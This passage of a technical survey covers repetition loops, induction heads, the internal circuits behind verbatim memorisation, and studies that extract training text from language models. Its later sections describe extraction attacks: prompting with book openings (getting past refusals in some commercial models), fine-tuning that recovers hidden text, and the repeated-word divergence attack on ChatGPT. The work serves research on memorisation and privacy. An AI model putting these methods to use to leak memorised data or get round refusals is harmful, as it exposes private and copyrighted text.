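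The same features also became active when a user asked the model to repeat a question, or when the model restated the options in a multiple-choice task, though the team had expected harmless repetition to involve other features. This suggests that the model handles spontaneous loops and requested copying in partly the same way, but it doesn't show that they start the same way. If a natural loop switches to ordinary copying around its second cycle, as Mahaut and Franzon suggest, it should share features with requested copying from then on, however it began.

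*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports similar features in the middle and final layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Activating them increased repetition, while activating other features with the same strength did not. This control matters because activating random neurons also caused loops in Hiraoka and Inui's experiment. However, a feature describes the model's state and doesn't identify the component that produced it. A feature that represents repetition could receive input from induction heads, from heads that find earlier copies of the current token, or from both.

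### Switching off induction heads during a loop

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested induction heads in natural loops more directly. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and ranked its 1,024 heads by prefix-matching score. They then took 100 looping texts generated by greedy decoding and silenced the highest-ranked heads from the start of each loop.

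Silencing the top 3 percent of attention heads (31 heads) sharply reduced loops, but silencing larger shares brought some of them back. Silencing random heads also reduced loops somewhat. Switching off the repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced loops by up to 40 percent.

This is the most direct evidence that induction heads sustain natural loops, but it is weakened by the finding that silencing random heads also reduces looping. A loop can still be fragile at its second occurrence, and under greedy decoding even a small disturbance can change one token and send the text in another direction. Only the extra reduction from silencing induction heads rather than random ones is evidence about induction.

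Doan and colleagues also tested how the heads and neurons work together. They showed the model ten labelled examples of letter or word sequences, some with a pattern (such as X H X H) and some without, and asked it to classify another. Removing the induction heads lowered the share of patterned sequences the model recognised by about 50 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Removing 250 late repetition neurons lowered it by about 40 to 68 points, and removing both lowered it by more than 90 points in three of five tasks.

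They conclude that induction heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons, which make the model repeat. The results fit this idea but don't establish it. If the neurons received all their information from the induction heads, removing the heads would already cut off that information, and removing the neurons as well would have no further effect. The additional damage suggests that the neurons have other inputs, or that each ablation left some of the heads or neurons it targeted working. Recording the neurons' activity while the heads are switched off would be a better test.

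### An experiment with the opposite result

A small independent project on GPT-2 Small found that removing induction heads made the model more repetitive. The researcher ablated the six strongest induction heads and measured how often tokens recurred within a window of 20 tokens. This repetition score rose by 0.31 on average, whereas ablating other heads chosen at random lowered it by 0.02. After "The capital of India is", the intact model's top prediction was "home", and the ablated model's was "India".

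The effect was largest with about four heads removed and shrank as the researcher removed more. It also appeared in GPT-2 Medium but was weaker. Restoring the original activity in the ablated model removed 96.5 percent of the difference. This confirms that the change came from the missing activity but doesn't explain why losing that activity increases repetition.

Six heads are about 4 percent of the 144 in GPT-2 Small, close to the 3 percent whose removal reduced loops in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of heads removed therefore doesn't explain the disagreement with Doan and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several other ways that could explain it.

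The studies define repetition differently. The GPT-2 project counted nearby repeated tokens, while Doan and colleagues looked for a sequence of ten tokens recurring at regular intervals. The loops in Mahaut and Franzon's larger models averaged about 25 tokens. A cycle of 25 different tokens wouldn't raise a score based only on repeats within 20 tokens, but a text that keeps using the word "India" without entering a cycle would score highly. An ablation could therefore increase nearby repeats while reducing long loops.

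The timing also differs. Doan and colleagues switched off the heads when a loop had just begun, whereas the GPT-2 project compared models that lacked the heads from the start of their output. Without induction heads, a model is worse at using its context to predict what comes next. In ordinary text, this could leave it with fewer good continuations and make it repeat recent words. Once a loop has begun, the context most strongly supports continuing it, so the same loss could help the model stop repeating.

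Ivgi and colleagues found that weaker models repeat more, which somewhat supports the idea that damage can cause repetition. Removing important heads weakens a model, which may also be why loops returned when Doan and colleagues silenced more of them. They saw broken output in their classification tests when they removed several induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B. But general damage can't fully explain the GPT-2 result, because removing random heads did not increase repetition there. If damage caused that repetition, it would have to be damage specific to what induction heads do.

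Some of the removed heads may also have been suppressing copying. If the six ablated heads included GPT-2 Small's copy-suppression head, which attends like an induction head, the ablation would have removed a component that limits repetition. The same problem could affect the Llama results, because Doan and colleagues chose heads only by where they attend. Silencing more heads may have meant silencing more of those that opposed the loop.

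Model size could also contribute. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and many more heads that could compensate for the missing ones. The weaker effect in GPT-2 Medium is consistent with this, but two models from one old family aren't enough to establish a trend. Running both experiments on the same model, with both measures of repetition, would show which of these differences matter.

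### How a loop starts and how it continues

Most of these interventions begin too late to test what starts a loop. Hiraoka and Inui, and later Doan and colleagues, switched components off only once a sequence had begun to appear for the second time, so their results concern whether the loop continues. These results support a role for copying heads and repetition neurons at that stage, though many loops continued after the neurons were switched off.

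The evidence that induction heads start loops is weaker. In the natural loops Mahaut and Franzon studied, the heads shared with ordinary copying contributed little before the second cycle. In the GPT-2 project, the model repeated more words when its strongest induction heads were disabled, so that kind of repetition can start without them.

But copying can begin before a loop meets the researchers' definition. In one of Hiraoka and Inui's examples, Pythia is writing about a recipe and repeats "I also added a little more" with garlic powder, onion powder, oregano and then basil, after which it repeats the basil sentence over and over. A test for ten identical tokens detects the loop only around the basil sentences, although the model was already reusing the sentence frame. Copying heads could have supplied that frame, and the exact loop could have started when the model had no new ingredients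 to add. To test this, researchers would need to switch off the heads while the model is still adding new ingredients.

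## Experiments inside trained models on memorised text

Copying heads cannot supply the first words of a regurgitated passage, because those words are not in the prompt. The heads might help the model identify the passage, or copy later parts of it if the passage repeats itself. To find out, researchers have looked for the components a model needs to recite training text and checked whether it also uses them to copy text from earlier in the context.

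### Words that trigger a passage

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-Neo 125M the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 training passages and had it generate the next 50 with greedy decoding. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages. The comparison group was the 12,422 passages for which it matched at most the first ten of those tokens.

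The researchers then replaced the tokens of each opening with random ones, one at a time. In a newsletter's sign-up notice, changing the word "email" cut the match from 50 tokens to 5, although the word came about 20 tokens before the model began to write. On average, though, these changes affected memorised passages less than other text. An opening that isn't memorised has many continuations of similar probability, so a small change can switch the model from one to another.

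When the model generated its first new token, attention head 2 in layer 1 attended mostly to the rarest words in the opening, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with word frequency. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking it up. Unlike an induction head, this head attends to rare words whether or not they follow an earlier match.

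*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* tests triggers in a more controlled way. Huang, Yang and Potts trained two copies of a partly trained Pythia model further on the same data, but inserted extra passages into the data for one copy. The passages came from web pages newer than the Pile, so only that copy had seen them.

As the model trained on the passages recited one, the researchers replaced the activity at one prompt token at a time with activity from unrelated text. Many of the memorised words did not change, and later words changed less often than earlier ones. Some dependencies between words were much like those in ordinary writing, such as that of a closing bracket on the opening bracket. The model that had never seen the passages could also predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens.

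The words that did depend on the prompt mostly relied on activity in the middle layers, which tends to represent meaning more than exact spelling. This fits how a larger Pythia model responded to altered openings of *Harry Potter*. It still produced the memorised continuation when the family's street was changed to Oak Street, but not when their surname was changed to Kingsley.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trigger tokens encode only some of the later words and that ordinary language modelling produces the rest. They disturbed one position at a time, so the experiment may miss information that several tokens carry at once and understate how much the prompt contributes. A word that no longer depends on the prompt may still come from memory, because the words the model has just written can serve as a new trigger.

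### Storing the text and finding it

In the same study, the researchers tested which weights have to change for a model to memorise a passage. They trained three versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia checkpoint: one in which all weights could change, one in which only the MLP layers could, and one in which only the attention heads could. In the MLP-only version, the frozen attention heads had already learned from ordinary text but could not adapt to the new passages.

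When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80 percent as many as the fully trainable model. Only the MLP layers had changed, so everything the model had learned about the passage must have been in them. To recite the passage, the MLP layers also needed information about the preceding words, which attention heads trained on other text supplied. The result suggests that MLP layers store the text and that the model reuses its existing attention to find it.

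The division between attention and MLP layers is not absolute, since neither partly frozen model memorised any passage at one exposure per 50,000 examples. Training both kinds of component therefore seems to help when exposures are rare. Attention heads also contain only 17 percent of this model's weights, compared with 35 percent for the MLP layers, so training attention alone may have failed partly because the heads had too little capacity. The frozen heads would have included any induction heads the model had, so the experiment shows that existing attention is good enough for recall, but not which heads are responsible.

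Huang and colleagues measured this reuse by inserting activity from the model that had memorised the passages into the one that had not. They could make the second model produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. For each MLP layer they calculated

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here *p_out* is the success rate when the second model receives the output of the first model's MLP layer. For *p_in*, it receives only the input to that layer and processes it with its own weights, and for *p_none* it receives neither. If *R* is 1, the second model's MLP layer, which has never seen the passage, works as well as the first model's. *R* was also calculated for attention, and it was above 0.5 in most layers for both. It fell to about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. These components are the most likely places for information specific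 to the passages.

Models can also recall memorised sequences without the usual two-step induction circuit. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. Some had only one attention layer, which is too few for that circuit, but still memorised many sequences. Models without working attention failed to learn them.

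Nguyen and colleagues switched the models to new sequences halfway through training, and by the end the models had forgotten the old ones. When they combined the old MLP weights with the new attention weights, accuracy on the old sequences rose above chance. The old MLP weights could therefore restore some recall, even with attention weights adapted to different data. In the trained one-layer model they examined, the attention heads had learned to read from fixed positions, which gave the MLP layers a consistent description of each sequence.

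The models also learned the second set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model memorised some new sequences after a single exposure, meaning it reached at least 90 percent accuracy per token on them. Huang and colleagues found nothing comparable in ordinary language models. After one exposure in a batch of 128 examples, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce only about 12 tokens of a normal passage and 5 of a shuffled one. Nguyen's models had trained only on memorisation, so they show that the architecture can memorise this fast but not how often this happens with real text.

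### Early and late layers

Stoehr and colleagues also used gradients to locate memorised text. Gradients measure how much a small change in each weight would affect the model's prediction of a passage. For memorised passages, gradients were relatively large in the lower layers, especially in the value weights of the rare-word head. The researchers then adjusted only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients, trying to make the model forget memorised passages without changing its other output. After ten updates, this removed more memorised text and damaged other output less than adjusting all the weights did. Adjusting a random 0.1 percent did not work. Teaching the model an alternative wording was harder than making it forget the original.

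But some of the forgotten text was still in the model. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure, then reworded the prompts or changed where they ended. For this method and a similar one that adjusts all the weights, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. The edits had made each passage harder to elicit with one particular prompt but had not erased it.

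Some of what Stoehr and colleagues found in the lower layers may also reflect text that is easy to predict from its opening. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, point out that 54 percent of the samples in that study are computer code. They call a memorised passage a "guess" if its opening largely determines the rest, for example because the text repeats itself or follows a template, and "recall" otherwise.

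To test these categories, they trained image-recognition networks to sort passages into guess, recall and not memorised, using maps of the attention inside three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. The networks' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was at least 89 percent for every category. With an older four-category scheme, the lowest score for any category was 64.7 percent. That scheme had a separate category for passages memorised after few exposures, which the networks often confused with the others.

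For guesses, the most informative attention was in the lower layers, especially layer 6. It formed diagonal lines, which appear when each token in one stretch of text attends to the corresponding token in an earlier stretch, as would be expected if the model were copying from the prompt. For recall, the most informative attention was in the top layers and linked each token to the few just before it. Dentan and colleagues suggest that these short links fill the gaps between the words that the trigger encodes.

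Part of this result follows from how the categories are defined. If a passage counts as a guess because its second half resembles its first, we should expect attention between matching words. The method also shows which attention helps a separate network tell the categories apart, not which attention the language model needs.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) provides a useful check because it excludes code and passages with repeated wording. The study used 64 of the remaining memorised passages in each of several Pythia models, mainly the one with a billion parameters. It measured how closely the weight changes from training on a passage matched the direction that would improve the model's prediction of that passage. The match was closest in the lower layers and in the MLP layers. The lower layers therefore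 matter even for text that a model cannot simply copy from its prompt, and Dentan's categories alone do not explain this.

When Eichin and colleagues set the most influential 0.002 percent of the billion-parameter model's internal weights to zero, the model could recite almost none of the passages. Most of these weights were in attention layers. This may not contradict the evidence for MLP storage, because the ranking added up each weight's influence over all 64 passages. It would therefore place weights that many passages share above weights that store only one.

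Removing a single attention head in the first layer had nearly the same effect, leaving the model able to recite only 6 of the 64 passages. A first-layer head cannot be the second step of an induction circuit, but it could be the first, and Eichin and colleagues don't establish what this one does. Removing it also raised the model's prediction error on other text by about 0.25, which increased perplexity by 28 percent. Exact recitation is easy to disrupt, because if damage made just one token in 20 wrong at random, only 19 percent of 32-token continuations would remain intact. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, the researchers found no single head with this effect, perhaps because the function is spread across several heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant heads also reduces recitation.

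Early and later layers may contribute to recitation at different stages. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers work out which passage to recall and later ones turn that into a confident prediction. In the models it compares, the probability of the next token rises sharply only in the later layers, and rises further for memorised text. This would explain why Eichin and colleagues could stop recitation by intervening in the early layers, while Dentan and colleagues saw its clearest signs in the later ones.

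### Starting a passage and continuing it

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) asked whether a model uses the same components to start reciting a passage as to continue it. They searched about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts for ones that GPT-Neo 125M completed perfectly and found 4,047. They then shortened each opening until the model no longer followed the original text, which left openings one token short of triggering the passage.

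To study the start, they paired each opening with a similar sentence that the model had not memorised but would continue with the very token the memorised passage needed. To study continuation, they used two versions of the same opening, one extended by the memorised token and the other by the token the model preferred. They estimated the effect of patching each connection between components, then looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduced the difference between the paired texts. Their measure of success was

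faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where *b* is the whole model's performance on the original text, *b′* its performance on the altered text, and *m* the performance of the selected connections. They required a score of at least 0.85. For starting a passage, 141 connections, or 0.43 percent of the total, scored 0.95. For continuing one, 14 connections scored 0.98. Random sets scored close to zero.

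Disrupting the starting connections also impaired recitation that had already begun, cutting the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97 to about 13 percent. But the 14 continuing connections reached a faithfulness of only 0.41 on the starting task. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the components that start a passage can also maintain it, while those that only maintain it cannot start it.

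The interventions were better at stopping recitation than at restarting it. On GitHub code, disrupting the starting connections lowered accuracy on memorised tokens from 77.6 to 9.3 percent. Using the continuing connections to return the model to a passage it had left raised accuracy only from 9.9 to 12.8 percent. The researchers saw the same imbalance in emails and general web text.

These results depend heavily on the paired texts. When the researchers replaced activity with zeros or averages, the circuits no longer worked. The starting task may also involve very little memory. In one example, the model must choose between a full stop and "who" after the words "South Korean fencer". The replacement activity comes from a sentence where the model would write a full stop anyway, so patching can produce the right token without the model recalling anything.

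The continuing circuit could be so small because the two versions of each opening differ only in their last token. A few connections that carry that token's influence forward might be enough. The model also does not have to copy from the context to continue a passage, since each recalled word makes the opening longer and more distinctive, which makes the next word easier to recall.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

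Copying and recall are easier to tell apart when they lead to different answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick used prompts that name the wrong capital, such as London for Poland. Across 62,992 combinations of country and city, Pythia-1.4B gave the city in the prompt 26 percent of the time and the memorised capital 43 percent. The memorised capital was more common for countries that appear often in the training data, and larger models also gave it more often.

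The researchers then changed the strength of the two heads they had identified, a "memory head" that favours the true capital and an "in-context head" that favours the city in the prompt. Multiplying the memory head's signal by −0.7, which reverses its effect, raised the share of answers from the prompt to 86 percent and cut memorised answers to 4 percent. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to 50 percent. Strengthening the in-context head raised the share of answers from the prompt by about 12 percentage points.

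The memory head mainly promotes geographical words, so adjusting the heads may not be a general way to switch between copying and recall. On a set of facts from other fields, the same adjustments made both the memorised answer and the prompt's answer less common, and invalid answers more common. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduces the finding that changing the strength of certain heads shifts the balance between the memorised answer and the prompt's answer. Pushing the model towards the prompt was easier than pushing it towards memory, as in the experiments of Farahani and colleagues.

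A different kind of intervention suggests that recitation and reading the prompt rely on partly separate weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) ranks directions in a model's weights by how sharply the model's overall error responds to changes along them. Directions with a strong response seem to support skills the model uses on many texts, while those with a weak response contribute more to recitation. Removing the directions with a weak response greatly reduced recitation and left the model coherent. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory, but had little effect on questions whose answers were in the supplied text. If recitation used the same weights as reading the prompt, the edit should have damaged both.

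### A control that would separate recall from copying

Regurgitation rarely involves this kind of conflict. If a memorised passage repeats itself, recall and copying predict the same words. One of Stoehr's examples, another newsletter notice, has an opening that begins and ends with "Sign up for Take Action Now and get". An induction head could therefore copy the next words, "three actions in your inbox every week", from the prompt. When the researchers changed one token of this opening, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and then returned to the memorised text. The "03" was probably the random token they had inserted, which the model copied before recalling the rest.

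Huang and colleagues found the same problem when they examined passages that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce although they were rare in its training data. They classed 54 percent as templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 17 percent as patterns such as number series or repeated sequences. The rest were variants of other texts or combinations of common phrases. In many cases, an earlier checkpoint of the model that had not yet seen the passage could already produce it or something close to it.

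Most studies control for this only partly. Stoehr and colleagues excluded passages in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, but the newsletter notice still qualified. Huang and colleagues excluded prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, but this does not remove shorter repetitions or those that arise later in the output. Eichin and colleagues used the strictest filter, and their models still recited the remaining passages, so a model can regurgitate without text to copy. However, Eichin and colleagues did not specifically switch off the induction heads, so those heads could still have contributed.

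A better test would use memorised passages in which no pair of consecutive tokens occurs twice anywhere in the prompt or continuation. Induction then never predicts the right token, and it predicts a wrong one when a common word such as "the" recurs. Researchers could silence the induction heads, and separately an equal number of random heads, while the model processes three kinds of text: these passages, memorised passages that do repeat themselves, and new text that appears twice in the prompt. If induction heads only copy, silencing them should ruin the model's predictions for the repeated new text, somewhat weaken those for the repetitive memorised passages, and harm those for the passages without repetition no more than silencing random heads does.

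The researchers should supply the correct text at every step and measure the probability of each next token, so that an early mistake does not affect later predictions. They should also run the test on a model that has never seen the passages, as Huang and colleagues did, and exclude the tokens that this model can predict. Even then, a passage can repeat an idea in different words, and the concept induction heads described by Feucht and colleagues might use the paraphrase to help predict a memorised word. A complete test would therefore have to disable those heads as well.

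## How much training text can be extracted from released models

Extraction studies measure how much of its training text a model can recite. They usually give the model the opening of a training text and check whether it writes the rest. The experiments inside trained models do not show how common such text is, because they used passages that the researchers already knew a model could recite.

A training sequence is *k*-extractable if its first *k* tokens make the model output the next *k* exactly under greedy decoding. Researchers most often set *k* to 50, or about 37 words. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) gives a more general definition in which the opening and the continuation can have different lengths. Under both definitions, a single wrong token in the continuation rules a passage out.

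Most people use models with sampling, which makes the result a matter of chance. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed calculating how likely a passage is to appear. For a 50-token passage, this probability is the product of the token probabilities, each calculated with the correct text up to that point:

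q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage comes out with probability 0.61. If every token has a probability of 0.90, the figure is only 0.005, although greedy decoding would reproduce both passages every time. The chance of getting the passage at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To reach 95 percent, the first passage takes four attempts and the second about 580.

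Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling would reveal. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B outputs exactly about one time in seven when sampled. Greedy decoding misses the passage because its output differs slightly. They also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61 percent of them exactly, while 1.42 percent had at least a 0.1 percent chance of appearing exactly under sampling. Counting versions with up to five token edits raised that share to at least 2.57 percent. Some of these edits are trivial, such as a space after a dash.

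### Ruling out prediction and copying

A match is evidence of memorisation only if the model could not easily have produced the text without memorising it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with passages from articles written later. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the single new passage behind the second figure turned out to contain training text.

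The same comparison reveals copying from the prompt. When the researchers gave a chat version of the model a passage to repeat, it repeated new passages as often as training passages.

### Model size, duplication and prompt length

The first extractions came from GPT-2. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated many samples from the model and selected those it gave unusually high probability. According to a survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the simplest version of this method yielded nine confirmed pieces of training text. Prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web pages and comparing its probabilities with those of smaller models yielded many more. The comparison helps filter out text that is merely predictable, because smaller models also give that text high probability.

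*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of training text a model reproduces grows with the model's size, the number of times the text appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount to the share reproduced. The pattern was less regular across model families. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported extracting gigabytes of training text from open models, and obtaining training text from ChatGPT with a repeated-word attack.

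Model size and duplication in the training data affect what a model stores in its weights. The effect of prompt length is harder to interpret, because a longer prompt identifies the passage more precisely but also gives the copying heads more text to copy from.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. About 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. In the same test on a novel published after the model's training, nothing except the copyright notice was extractable at any prompt length.

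The longer prompts seem to work mainly by helping the model recall *Beloved*. If copying from them were enough, some of the new novel should have become extractable too. Copying heads may still have made some names and phrases more probable in both books. This test could miss that effect because it only counts passages whose 50 tokens are probable as a whole sequence.

The study also illustrates the effect of duplication. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and it reproduced only four short passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources.

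### Differences between books and between models

The main experiments in the same study covered 200 books and 14 open models. The researchers chose half the books at random and selected the rest to include popular titles, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta. At intervals of about ten characters through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the book's next 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one continuation whose probability reaches a chosen threshold.

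The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued. Both are in Books3, a collection that all three models were trained on.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% probability | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
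| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Extraction rates vary too much between books for an average to describe them well. Only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* was. For most of the 200 books, the model's coverage was below 2 percent even at a threshold of 0.1 percent.

Model size explains only part of the variation. At that threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1 percent coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9 percent for a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 5.8 percent for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Newer Llama models also generally memorised more than older ones of similar size. Differences in training probably matter, but the study does not identify which ones.

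Each coverage calculation starts from the real text, so high coverage does not mean that a model can write out the whole book. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time. Its context held at most 3,000 tokens, so the opening soon dropped out and the model was continuing text it had generated. The researchers intervened only when it would have stopped at the end of a chapter, by inserting the next chapter heading. The output was almost identical to the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

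A model can also memorise text that it almost never outputs. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper et al.) compares *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author. Passages covering 68.5 percent of the older book were more probable in Llama 3.1 70B than any unseen passage in the newer one, which suggests that the model had memorised them. But the model would likely output only 12.3 percent of the book verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

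### Books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply was close to the original, they repeatedly asked for more without supplying any further text from the book. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they first had to overcome refusals.

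They measured the result by near-verbatim recall:

recall = words in long matching blocks / words in the book

The measure finds blocks of matching text in two passes. It first joins matching stretches separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins blocks across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only those with at least 100 matching words, not counting the words in the gaps. It can miss text that appears in the wrong order, so it tends to underestimate how much a model reproduced.

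These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other combinations of book and model gave 10 percent or less, though even the 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the first phase.

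Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's low score is also partly due to its refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more memorised text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals.

The procedure still worked on some of these systems in December 2025. The results are a poor guide to later models, which could refuse more consistently or, if the trend among Llama models continues, memorise more.

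### Text recovered after fine-tuning

Refusals can hide memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of passages from other books. Some outputs contained more than 460 consecutive words of the original. Even fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text from other authors' books.

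Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, but this figure is much less reliable. It counts every word in a match of at least five words, combined across 100 outputs for each passage. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that such short matches can be coincidences. The summaries in the prompts also supply names, events and distinctive words from the book, which a model can reassemble into a short match without having memorised it. Liu and colleagues removed five-word sequences that already appeared in the prompt, but this does not catch rearranged words. They also did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches to expect without memorisation.

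Liu and colleagues' breakdown by length supports the objection about short matches. When the fine-tuning and test authors differed, 76.6 percent of the words they counted were in matches of only five to nine words. But the longest matches are hard to explain without memorisation, and Cooper accepts them as genuine. In GPT-4o's output, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline*.

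### Recall and copying in a long extraction

The long passages that models produced from summaries are good evidence of recall from the weights, because the prompts did not contain that text for a copying head to reuse. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9 percent came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. Across the models, these other parts tended to resemble the prompt in meaning, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that recall often depends on activity that represents meaning more than exact spelling.

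In a long extraction, it is harder to tell recall from copying, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt and the context soon contains thousands of words of the book. Even a little copying could make a passage noticeably easier to extract. If copying raised the probability of 10 tokens in a 50-token passage from 0.90 to 0.99, and the other 40 stayed at 0.90, the chance of extracting the whole passage would rise from 0.5 to 1.3 percent.

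Copying earlier output could also interfere with extraction. Ahmed and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated text it had already written, and that changing the frequency and presence penalties greatly affected how much of *Harry Potter* they recovered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of *The Great Gatsby* also contains extensive repetition. Copying heads could have caused these repetitions, but the models may instead have failed to track their position in the book and generated the same passage from the weights again.

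Researchers could use open models to check whether longer prompts mainly help with the words that an induction head could predict. Ahmed and colleagues could not check this for the commercial models because they had no access to token probabilities.

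## Why repeating one word can release training text

A prompt built around one repeated word gives a model almost nothing to copy except that word. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to keep repeating a single word. It did so several hundred times and then diverged, meaning it dropped the task and wrote something else. The new text was often nonsense, but a small part of it matched training text word for word.

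### What ChatGPT released

With $200 worth of queries, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, reports 27,171 for the same cost. The longest passage had over 4,000 characters. ChatGPT produced 93 percent of the passages only once, which suggests that more queries would have recovered many more.

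OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers combined four public training sets into nine terabytes of web text. They counted output as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in this text. They chose that threshold after looking for overlap between news articles too recent to be in such datasets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length.

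Some matches, such as alphabetical lists of countries, are weak evidence of memorisation. Others are very strong evidence, including a bitcoin address that no model could have produced by chance. The method also missed many matches. The researchers found 150 of 494 outputs by searching the web by hand, but only 70 of the 494 were in the nine terabytes.

When ChatGPT was given short random prompts, only 0.02 percent of the tokens it wrote belonged to a matching sequence. Repeating a word raised this rate about 150-fold, to roughly 3 percent. The increase is so large partly because ChatGPT's rate with random prompts was unusually low. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without conversational training, reached 0.85 percent with random prompts.

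Training ChatGPT for conversation hid the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. ChatGPT completed 3.5 percent of them exactly, and the instruct model completed 75 percent.

### One-token words and longer words

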